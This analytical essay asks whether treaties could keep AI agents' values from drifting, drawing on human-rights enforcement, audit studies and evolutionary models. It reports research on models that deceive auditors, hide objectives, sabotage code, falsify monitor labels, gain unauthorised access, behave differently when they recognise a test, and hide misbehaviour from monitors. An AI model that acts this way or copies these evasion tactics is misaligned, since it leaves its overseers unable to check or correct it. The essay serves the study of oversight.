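Beth Simmons, a political scientist, reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argues that human rights treaties work mainly through people inside a country. Lawyers cite them in court, campaigners use them to recruit supporters, and legislators have to discuss whether to ratify them. She found the largest improvements in countries that were partly democratic or in political transition. People in stable democracies already had most of the rights in the treaties, and people under secure dictatorships could neither sue nor organise.

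Hungary and Poland fit this account fairly well, since their governments could still lose elections. The account also suggests that a treaty on AI would need someone within each party, whether a person or an agent, who cares about the value and can safely complain about its loss.

Christopher Fariss questioned the data on human rights abuse in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014). Researchers usually score countries from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Those organisations now have more sources than they did in the 1970s, and count more kinds of treatment as abuse. Suppose a country's police abuse 1,000 people one year and monitors find 20 per cent of the cases. If the police later abuse 600 people and monitors find half, recorded cases rise from 200 to 300 even though abuse has fallen.

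Recorded abuses: 1,000 × 0.2 = 200, then 600 × 0.5 = 300

Recorded abuse can rise by 50 per cent while actual abuse falls by 40 per cent if the standard for reporting it becomes stricter. Fariss built a statistical model that let the standard behind annual human rights reports change over time, but held it fixed for records of mass killings, which researchers revise as evidence emerges. In this model, respect for human rights had improved, and countries that had ratified the convention against torture did better than others instead of worse.

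David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov (2018) replied that the data on killings produced the result. When they replaced the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, the model produced the same improvement. The improvement disappeared when they let every kind of abuse influence the scores equally. Fariss is surely right that a changing standard can distort the record, but his critics have a strong case that data on killings alone cannot show how torture changed.

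The same doubt applies to democratic erosion, because much of the data comes from experts' judgements. Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) looked at more objective signs, such as how often leaders lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline in the past decade. The experts may have become stricter, or leaders may be undermining democracy in ways that don't show up in these signs.

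### Where AI agents differ from states

All these regimes relied on indirect evidence of values. The EU reviewed laws and checked milestones, the African Union watched for seizures of power, and human rights monitors collected reports of abuse. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention mostly had to trust what other members told them. This worked best when a change in values left a public trace. A government that turns against a minority usually needs laws, orders and officials to act on its hostility, but an AI agent can acquire a new disposition without writing anything down.

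In other ways AI agents should be easier to hold to values than states are. In 2010 nobody could test in advance how Hungary's government would use a large majority, but developers can run thousands of copies of an agent in staged situations, including ones that have not yet arisen. Developers can also keep old versions, so if inspectors' tools improve, inspectors can test the old and new versions with the same tools, which would avoid the problem Fariss identified. And if an agent has changed for the worse, its developer can restore an earlier version, whereas the EU had to wait for an election. However, an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, which could limit how much these tests reveal.

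But copying also makes delay more harmful. Hungary had one vote in the EU throughout the 278 weeks between passing its child protection law and removing the restrictions, whereas agents can multiply during a delay. If the growth rates from the first example applied each week, restrained agents would fall from half of the population to about 6.5 per cent over those 278 weeks.

Recovery would also be harder. The Poles and Hungarians who disagreed with their governments each still had a vote at the next election. But among competing agents, those that still hold a value are the most likely to object to its loss, and they make up a shrinking share of the population.

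## Can the values of an AI system be inspected?

An AI agent can do everything its makers hoped for and still have learned the wrong goal. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because they had learned to go right. A test with the coin in its usual place could not have revealed this, since going right and going for the coin would have led to the same behavior.

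### What an inspector would have to know

Inspectors of values are trying to predict how an agent will act in situations that nobody has yet put it in. Some of these situations are ordinary but rare, and for those it helps to run many tests. An agent that fails with probability p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when

p ≈ 3/n

An inspector who sees 3,000 passes and no failures can therefore be fairly confident that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 times. That is weak assurance for the ten powers in the first example, which ran a million agents each. If every agent met one such situation a day, there could still be 10,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests, which is too many for a human examiner but feasible for software.

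The formula assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the agent will meet, but nobody can fairly sample situations that have not happened yet. For example, inspectors can only simulate a world in which agents no longer need people, and hope that the agent would respond the same way in the real one.

Inspectors would also have to look at agents in groups. Pierucci and colleagues argue that agents that each pass an audit alone can drift into collusion when they interact, because each pursues its own assigned goal and the harm comes from the combination. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

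### Behaviour, internal workings and training records

The simplest evidence comes from watching what a model does. Inspectors can question it, give it simulated jobs, or have it choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times. Pierucci and colleagues cite research that turned such choices into estimates of what a model prefers. In a model of this kind, each outcome has a score u, and the chance that the AI picks outcome A over outcome B is

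P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s measures how much the AI's choices vary from one occasion to the next. If A's score is higher by exactly s, the AI picks A 84 per cent of the time. Larger language models made more coherent choices than smaller ones, which suggests that they have something like stable preferences for an inspector to find.

But a model's stated choices may differ from what it does with real money or real tools. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls behaviour tests "only proxies for real-world misalignment". Tests can also miss a disposition that rarely shows, or one that produces good behaviour in every situation the inspectors think of, as in CoinRun.

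Inspectors who have a model's weights can examine the numbers it computes as it works. They might train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a pattern that accompanies deception, or have a second model describe the numbers in plain language. In principle this could reveal an aim that the model never acts on during a test. Anthropic has also trained models to report behaviours they learned in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model. Researchers have to calibrate all these methods on cases where they already know the answer, so the methods may fail on a disposition unlike any they have studied.

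Training records reveal what a developer rewarded and which examples the model learned from. They may be the best evidence of a developer's intentions, since a company that retrained its agents to stop helping people who cannot pay would probably leave a trail. They are weaker evidence of the result. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data can pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that the same examples can have little effect alone and a marked one as part of a larger set. Screening training data therefore does not guarantee the values that result. (Both teams went looking for such data, so their findings don't tell us how often it turns up by accident.)

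Tests after training can catch some problems that data screening misses. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that training models on statements they took to be false could make them broadly misaligned, and that standard tests could detect this even though filters did not flag the data. According to the study, misalignment that appears only under particular conditions would be much harder to catch.

### An audit with a known answer

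It is usually impossible to check whether an audit has identified a model's values correctly, because nobody knows what those values are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues solved this problem by giving a model a hidden objective themselves. The objective was to please reward models, the automated systems that grade a model's answers during training.

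Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about 52 odd biases that these judges supposedly had, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases and to keep quiet about its objective. The model also exploited biases left out of this second step, so it had acquired a disposition that extended to new situations, not just a set of habits.

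Four teams then had three days to look for anything concerning in the model, without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the planted objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

This is discouraging for treaties, because weights and training data are what governments and companies will be most reluctant to share, for the secrecy reasons discussed earlier. But the evidence about access comes from a single team that lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. The planted objective may also have been unusually easy to find from the records, because they contained documents describing the biases. Value drift caused by competition would leave no such documents.

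### Larger audits in 2026

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of exercise on 56 models, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some copies flattered every user. Others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, or gave Anthropic employees nothing but positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The researchers also trained the models not to confess to the planted behaviours.

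The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run, it investigated a model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs on each model with each set of tools. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of these sets.

| What the auditor could use | Successful runs (%) |
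|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5 |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0 |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model write the user's side of conversations | 53.2 |
| Chat, plus reports from a standard set of automated behaviour tests | 30.9 |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3 |

The two most successful tools in the table do not require the model's weights, so the prospects for outside inspectors are better than one would expect from the failure of Marks's fourth team. The inspector does have to control the format of the model's input, which a public chat window does not allow. A treaty could provide that control through a supervised connection, without giving anyone a chance to copy the model.

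The auditor's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Averaged across its tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. The rate was only 22.2 per cent with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger training. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on this harder group.

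Tools that look inside the model raised the auditor's average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the auditor did slightly worse with the tools. Some tools produced evidence that the auditor failed to use. With a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool highlighted the format of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about code.

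A treaty's inspectors would also have to avoid accusing honest parties, and *AuditBench* is less informative about this. Nine wrong guesses cost the auditor nothing if the tenth was right, whereas under a treaty each would be a false accusation. One result is a warning here: models pushed towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have. Suppose inspectors caught 22 per cent of cheats, as the auditor did in the hardest group, and wrongly accused 5 per cent of honest parties. With a gain from cheating of 10, the deterrence condition would then require a penalty of more than

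10 / (0.22 − 0.05) ≈ 59

compared with about 11 for the best inspections considered earlier.

Future audits could turn out better or worse than this. Models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 are now available to run them, but Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than concerning behaviours that emerge more diffusely, as drift presumably would.

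In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an audit on five models, three of which Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and did not flag the two benign models. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made the task easier. Five models are also too few to establish error rates. An audit that missed a third of saboteurs would still catch all three about 30 per cent of the time, and one that wrongly flagged 30 per cent of benign models would clear both about half the time.

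### Rivals as inspectors

In all these audits, the researchers had planted what the auditors were looking for and had no reason to obstruct the search. Treaty inspections would involve rivals. The closest precedent is from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sabotage, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more often willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

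The two companies examined each other's models without exchanging weights. Each relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. But the arrangement was friendly, because both companies had volunteered, the models were already on sale, and neither faced a penalty for a bad result.

Inspectors may not need a developer's agreement to test a model that is on sale. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. In these simulations, it found models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor other AI systems. This approach is a little like sampling the air to detect illegal CFC production, as scientists have done. But it works only for models that outsiders can use, and a developer's most powerful models may never be released.

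Outsiders know much less about those internal models and about a developer's private evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator, assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They based the review solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, whereas an American inspector at Votkinsk would not have accepted a Soviet veto over his findings. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future.

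Full access doesn't prevent surprises either. Anthropic has all three kinds of evidence about its own models, yet by the start of September 2026 it had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which the company's models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

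### When the model recognises the test

Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so a model may pass an inspection by displaying values it does not have. Anthropic publishes a measure of how often such recognition affects behaviour, based on the number of audit transcripts in which a model internally treats the situation as a test and makes a substantive choice differently as a result.

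*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the figure was 43 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. It had been 32 per cent for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5.

A model that thinks it is in a test might become more careful, or it might take a risk that it would avoid in real life, so these figures do not mean that Mythos 5.2 was hiding bad behaviour in 43 per cent of its audits. The LessWrong post criticises Anthropic for saying little about which of these happens, or how much difference it makes.

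A model's ability to recognise tests could make an audit slightly inaccurate or useless, depending on how many tests it recognises and which ones. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of the situations it thinks are real and never in those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 43 per cent of tests, the audit will find misbehaviour in about 1.1 per cent of cases, so inspectors will underestimate the problem by a little less than half. If it recognises 99 per cent, they will find misbehaviour in only 0.02 per cent of cases and may well conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Even at 43 per cent, the audit could mislead badly if the model recognised the tests with the highest stakes.

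A model's ability to recognise tests is less of a problem for inspectors who can look inside it. Anthropic's figures come from examining the model's internal workings, so its staff can exclude the tests that the model seems to have recognised, or compare its behaviour in those tests with its behaviour in the rest. An inspector who sees only the model's answers would have to rely on it to mention its suspicions. Developers can also try to make recognition harmless. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, though inspectors would need some way to confirm that it does.

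### Changes after the inspection

Even an accurate inspection applies only to the version inspected, and developers update their models often. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test based only on a model's answers can guarantee that its good behaviour will survive an update.

A toy model with two weights gives the idea. It multiplies its input by a × b. One version has a = 1 and b = 1, and another has a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both multiply every input by 1, so no question an inspector could ask would tell them apart. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the other, so a small training step changes the product by an amount roughly proportional to

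a² + b²

This is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second, so the same update changes the second version's behaviour about 50 times as much. A large model has billions of weights, so it has more room for differences that don't show in its answers.

Bakman and colleagues also built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and refusal of harmful requests, then failed them after a single update on harmless data. They deliberately trained the models to do this and do not claim that ordinary models are so fragile. But a developer that wanted to deceive treaty inspectors could train a model this way, have it approved and then update it.

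Inspectors could examine a model again after each update, which is practical if the model changes only a few times a year. This would be much harder for agents that keep learning as they work, because each copy might develop differently and inspectors would have to keep testing a sample of copies.

### What copies make possible

Being able to copy a model partly makes up for these difficulties. For one thing, it lets an inspector ask the same question twice. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes tests in which users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, its maker, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Any one of these answers would have looked reasonable alone, but the researchers could see the bias because they were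 able to change one detail and keep the rest of the conversation the same.

Unlike a person, each fresh copy of a model starts with no memory of earlier tests, so an inspector can repeat a question while varying the user's nationality, wealth or ability to retaliate, and measure the effect of each. This would test fairly directly whether an agent treats people well only when it benefits from doing so.

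Scale helps too. Anthropic and its collaborators generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between principles, and found that models from four developers responded very differently to many of them. If inspectors ran 300,000 independent scenarios on last year's version of a model and on this year's, they could detect very small changes. Say that last year's version chose honesty over a sale half the time. The standard error of the difference between the two versions would be

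√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 300,000) ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percentage points. A fall from 50 to 49.5 per cent would be almost four times that, and so very unlikely to be chance. Small shifts of this kind are what a treaty on value drift would need to catch early, and finding them is easier in one respect than finding a hidden objective. Inspectors don't have to know what a model's values are to notice that its choices have changed. (They would still need to judge whether a change was for the worse.)

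Inspectors could also compare the internal activity of two versions of a model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent made this comparison before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. Anyone with both versions' weights could use this method to check a developer's claims about an update.

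AI systems often leave complete records of what they did. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly connected to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

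No historian could read a government's files so thoroughly. But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic was also searching for a type of event it could define, whereas a gradual loss of concern for other people might leave no single transcript that a reviewer would flag. Comparing versions of the model might reveal it.

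Much of this optimism therefore depends on access to old versions and complete logs, which the developer controls. A treaty could require developers to preserve both and give the other parties cryptographic fingerprints of them. An inspector could later use the fingerprints to confirm that a stored version was the original, without having kept a copy.

### What the law already tests

China sets the most explicit pass marks for the values of AI systems. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which turns that requirement into a test. The document's approach carried over into a national standard that took effect in November 2025.

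Under the 2024 document, a developer prepares a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including discrimination, inciting subversion of the state, and violating trade secrets. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Two further banks test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions it ought to answer, which cover subjects such as Chinese history and culture. This limit stops developers from passing by having a model refuse everything sensitive.

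Developers must also screen their training data. Human reviewers must find at least 96 per cent of a random sample of at least 4,000 items acceptable. The experiments on data screening showed that screening does not determine what a model will learn.

Although the Chinese rules refer to values, the examination measures outputs. A model could give approved answers about socialism without any tendency to act on them. The pass mark also allows rare failures. A model that gave unacceptable answers to 8 per cent of questions would pass a 1,000-question test about 99 per cent of the time. Such a test may be adequate for policing what chatbots tell the public, which seems to be the main aim, but it would reveal little about an agent that runs a business or a power grid.

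The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to addressing dispositions. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to consider a model's "propensities" when they look for sources of large-scale risk. The listed propensities include misalignment with human values, lawlessness, power-seeking, harmful resistance to changes to the model's goals, and collusion with other AI systems.

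These are dispositions in the full sense, but the code sets no pass mark for any of them. Developers choose suitable test methods, such as question sets, simulations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and decide how much risk is acceptable. They also agree to guard against models that deceive their evaluators and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators. The European rules call for a judgement about what a model is disposed to do, which developers still infer largely from its outputs in tests.

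The code does address change over time. Developers must update their reports to the EU's AI Office when they have reason to think their earlier assessment no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models. But the code treats a propensity as important because it could contribute to large-scale harm. If agents slowly became less willing to help people who cannot pay, a developer could plausibly conclude that the change would not contribute to such harm.

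China and the EU also examine each model or service separately, so their tests would miss any drift caused by selection alone. To detect it, an inspector would have to count the running copies of each model.

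## What survives when enforcers only partly see what agents value?

Audits of AI values make mistakes, and agents would adapt through retraining or selection to any audits that a treaty relied on. Whether restrained agents could still compete depends on how much more all this slows their growth than their rivals' growth. Economists have modelled the problem both with an enforcer, which inspects agents and penalises those that fail, and without one, where agents judge each other and decide how to treat each partner.

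### A model of imperfect enforcement

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats AI agents as a population that reproduces. An agent earns revenue and attention, which lead to more agents like it. People can slow the growth of agents they judge to be self-serving by restricting where those agents run or by withholding computing power and further training. The penalty π is the share of its new copies that an agent loses if it fails inspection. At π = 0.3, an agent that fails inspection leaves 70 copies instead of 100.

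Agents respond to inspection in one of four ways, and their copies inherit the response. Self-directed agents, called unrestrained agents so far, put everything into growth and risk being penalised. Compliant agents actually behave in ways that benefit people, which reduces their growth by a share c. Inspectors misjudge each of these two types with probability ε, so they let some self-directed agents through and penalise some compliant ones. Display agents are just as self-directed, but they give up a share c_D of their growth to pass the inspection, and they always pass. The fourth type gives up c_E to grow where inspectors have no control.

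If an agent with no costs or penalties would leave m copies in a period, the four types leave these numbers:

| Type | Copies per period |
|---|---|
| Self-directed | m[1 − (1 − ε)π] |
| Compliant | m(1 − c)(1 − επ) |
| Display | m(1 − c_D) |
| Avoids inspection | m(1 − c_E) |

The type that leaves the most copies gradually takes over. Compliant agents outgrow self-directed ones when

(1 − c)(1 − επ) > 1 − (1 − ε)π

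Multiplying out and collecting the terms in π gives a lower limit on the penalty:

π > c / (1 − 2ε + cε)

This is close to the earlier deterrence condition, with 1 − ε as the chance of catching a cheat and ε as the chance of accusing an honest party.

There is also an upper limit, which that condition did not have. A heavier penalty hurts compliant agents, because inspectors sometimes penalise them by mistake, but it does nothing to display agents. Compliant agents stay ahead of display agents only while (1 − c)(1 − επ) > 1 − c_D, or

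π < (c_D − c) / [ε(1 − c)]

The same formula applies to agents that avoid inspection, with c_E in place of c_D, so the smaller of the two sets the limit.

In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance reduces growth by 10 per cent, display by 15 per cent and avoiding inspection by 20 per cent, and inspectors misjudge 10 per cent of agents. Compliant agents then leave the most copies only if π is between about 0.123 and 0.556. The table shows the copies each type leaves as a fraction of m. Agents that avoid inspection always leave 0.800, so they never leave the most.

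| Penalty (π) | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Type that takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | Self-directed |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | Compliant |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | Display |

At a penalty of 0.9, display agents outgrow compliant ones by about 4 per cent a period. If the two start in equal numbers, only about 2 per cent of agents are compliant after 100 periods. Inspection results improve over that time, because inspectors accuse a tenth of a fully compliant population but nobody in a population of display agents. The treaty's members could easily mistake the change for success.

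Something similar has happened in training. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Lo and Zhao, penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

### When no penalty works

The lower limit can be higher than the upper one, in which case no penalty favours compliance. Lo and Zhao point this out but do not calculate when it happens. Setting their two limits equal gives the error rate at which the range closes:

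ε = (c_D − c) / [c(1 − c) + (2 − c)(c_D − c)]

With the costs in their example, this is 0.05 / 0.185, or about 27 per cent.

| Error rate (ε) | Penalties that favour compliance |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Anything above 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.22 |
| 0.30 | None |

The range of workable penalties becomes impractically narrow before it disappears. With an error rate of 25 per cent, the members would have to set the penalty between 0.19 and 0.22 without knowing the exact costs that determine those limits.

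If display reduces growth no more than compliance does, no penalty can make compliance the better choice, whatever the error rate. This is a real possibility for AI agents, because models already recognise many tests, apparently as a side effect of becoming more capable, so display need not reduce growth much. If display reduced growth by 20 per cent instead of 15, a treaty could work with a higher error rate, about 36 per cent. A larger reduction would not help further, because agents would then lose less growth by avoiding inspection.

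One important assumption in the model is that both kinds of mistake are equally likely, though they do different damage. A heavier penalty can make up for missed cheats, but false accusations make a heavy penalty backfire. In an earlier example, inspectors caught 22 per cent of cheats and wrongly accused 5 per cent of honest parties. With Lo and Zhao's costs, these inspectors could still make compliance win at any penalty above about 0.57. If they wrongly accused 10 per cent, no penalty would work. Inspectors should therefore accuse an agent only on strong evidence, even if they miss most cheats as a result.

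The other assumption is that display agents always pass inspection. If inspectors with a 10 per cent error rate also caught just 5 per cent of display agents, the upper limit in the example would disappear. Display agents already bear a heavier burden than compliant ones, so a small risk of being caught is enough to keep them at a disadvantage. The warning against heavy penalties therefore applies mainly to near-perfect display.

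### After the penalties end

Members may also stop enforcing a treaty, as Russia and the United States did with New START. Under Lo and Zhao's Proposition 8, when penalties end, the population of agents moves towards whichever remaining type grows fastest under the new conditions, regardless of the mix the penalties had produced. If nothing favours compliance any more, the least compliant type still present takes over. A period of strict enforcement therefore has a permanent effect only if it removes self-directed agents completely and nothing brings them back.

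The speed depends on the cost of compliance and on how many cycles of training and deployment go by. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 cycles fit into one human generation. If compliance costs 5 per cent of growth and there are 50 cycles, the ratio of compliant to self-directed agents falls in one human generation to

0.95^50 ≈ 0.077

of what it was. If 99 per cent of agents comply when the penalties end, about 88 per cent still comply after one human generation, 37 per cent after two and 4 per cent after three. Someone who checked after the first 25 years would see a fairly small change and might not expect the collapse that follows.

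The decline is slower, and stops short of zero, if people still favour compliant agents in some way. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people kept repairing these agents first after failures. During the first human generation, at least 87 per cent of behaviour on average was still aligned (their word for behaviour that benefits people). The long-run figures were 48, 20 and 38 per cent, which the population typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to approach. Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, also argues that engineering agents' personalities fails under selection, and that lasting alignment requires limits on how agents can be modified.

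Rewards can do the same work as penalties. Suppose people reward aligned agents with probability s and mistakenly reward self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. If a reward adds a share B to an agent's growth, Lo and Zhao show that selection favours full alignment when

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

With 90 per cent accuracy and a 10 per cent cost of alignment, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough.

But somebody has to judge the agents, and selection acts on the judges too. Telling aligned agents from self-directed ones takes effort, and people who make no effort may also benefit. Lo and Zhao find that if everyone benefits equally, selection eliminates the judges. If judges also get some private benefit, judging can survive, but only once enough others are doing it. Treaty members would face a similar temptation to leave inspections to others.

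Enforcers may also lose the ability to impose penalties. In another version of the model, people either rely on AI or keep the ability to manage without it, which slows their growth but protects them when AI systems fail. Selection favours an independent share of the population equal to the chance of a failure divided by the fraction of growth lost through independence. If failures occur in 3 per cent of human generations and independence reduces growth by 30 per cent, the share is 10 per cent. Lo and Zhao assume that the strength of the penalty is proportional to this share. If a fully independent society could impose a penalty of 0.5, a society with this share could impose only 0.05, less than half of what compliance needed in their example.

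### Partners that can see each other's values

Restraint might also survive without an enforcer, if agents' values affected how others treated them. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to model this, now called the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents act on their preferences, but how fast a preference spreads depends on the material payoff to the agents who hold it. A preference that leads agents to turn down a profit can still spread if others see it and treat those agents better because of it.

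A taste for retaliation is an example. Retaliating cannot undo the original harm and usually leaves the retaliator worse off. Yet *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) showed that agents inclined to retaliate can be more successful than others. A potential attacker that can see this inclination has a reason to leave them alone.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) showed that if agents see each other's preferences perfectly, a stable outcome has to be efficient, which means roughly that the agents could not all do better by behaving differently. If agents cannot see each other's preferences at all, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can increase its own payoff by changing only its own action. A hidden preference cannot influence how anyone else behaves, so it can only reduce the payoff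 of the agent that holds it. When no agent chooses its actions at random, stable outcomes still have to be efficient if preferences are almost perfectly visible, and still have to be Nash equilibria if preferences are almost invisible.

*Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2019) draws a similar conclusion from the wider literature. Evolution favours pure self-interest when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed, but self-interest is unstable in almost all games when everyone knows everyone else's preferences.

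### How well do agents have to read each other?

The prisoner's dilemma shows roughly how much accuracy this kind of check requires. Two agents each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each agent therefore earns more by defecting, whatever its partner does.

Now let a population contain two types. Defectors always defect. Conditional cooperators try to read their partner's type, and cooperate only if they think it is a conditional cooperator too. Each reading is correct with probability q. When two conditional cooperators meet, either may misread the other, so each earns an average of

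3q² + 5q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + 3q − q²

A defector that meets a conditional cooperator earns 5 if its partner misreads it and 1 if not, an average of 5 − 4q. In a population made up almost entirely of conditional cooperators, defectors do worse if

1 + 3q − q² > 5 − 4q, or q > (7 − √33)/2 ≈ 0.63

Once conditional cooperators are common, they can resist defectors if they read their partners correctly a little more than 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time.

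Conditional cooperation is harder to start. When conditional cooperators are rare, they meet almost only defectors. They earn 1 when they read a defector correctly and 0 when they don't, so their average payoff is q, the probability of a correct reading. Defectors earn 1 from each other, so conditional cooperators die out unless they read defectors perfectly.

They can spread if they cluster, so that some of their meetings are always with their own kind. The share of such meetings has to exceed

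(1 − q) / (1 + 2q − q²)

The table also gives the share of the population they need in order to grow without any clustering.

| Accuracy (q) | Payoff of conditional cooperators when common | Payoff of a defector among them | Share needed without clustering | Clustering needed when rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.44 | 2.60 | Cannot grow | 22% |
| 0.7 | 2.61 | 2.20 | 42% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 2.76 | 1.80 | 17% | 10% |
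| 0.9 | 2.89 | 1.40 | 6% | 5% |

Alger and Weibull likewise report that when rare types meet each other more often, evolution favours agents that give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do, rather than purely self-interested ones. AI agents may cluster more easily than animals, since a company or group of countries could have its agents deal mainly with one another.

This check on values works without a ruler. Agents don't have to agree on a penalty, and they lose nothing by imposing it, because an agent that recognises a defector earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Ending a treaty, by contrast, also hurts the party that ends it. Bostrom's moral code, whose followers favour one another, would work in much the same way.

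Conditional cooperators could also use their gains from cooperation to support other values. When q is 0.9, they earn 1.49 more per meeting than a defector among them. They could agree to work only with agents that also help people who cannot pay, spend up to that much on helping, and still keep defectors out. But an agent that deals honestly with its partners and helps nobody else is still a good partner, so every member of the group would be tempted to make an exception for it.

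### When agents can fake their values

The calculation treats q as fixed, but defectors gain by looking like cooperators. At 90 per cent accuracy, conditional cooperators earn 2.89. A defector that passed for one of them 48 per cent of the time would earn 2.92, before subtracting any loss from maintaining the disguise. If that loss were smaller than the defector's advantage, such defectors would spread and the conditional cooperators' accuracy would fall.

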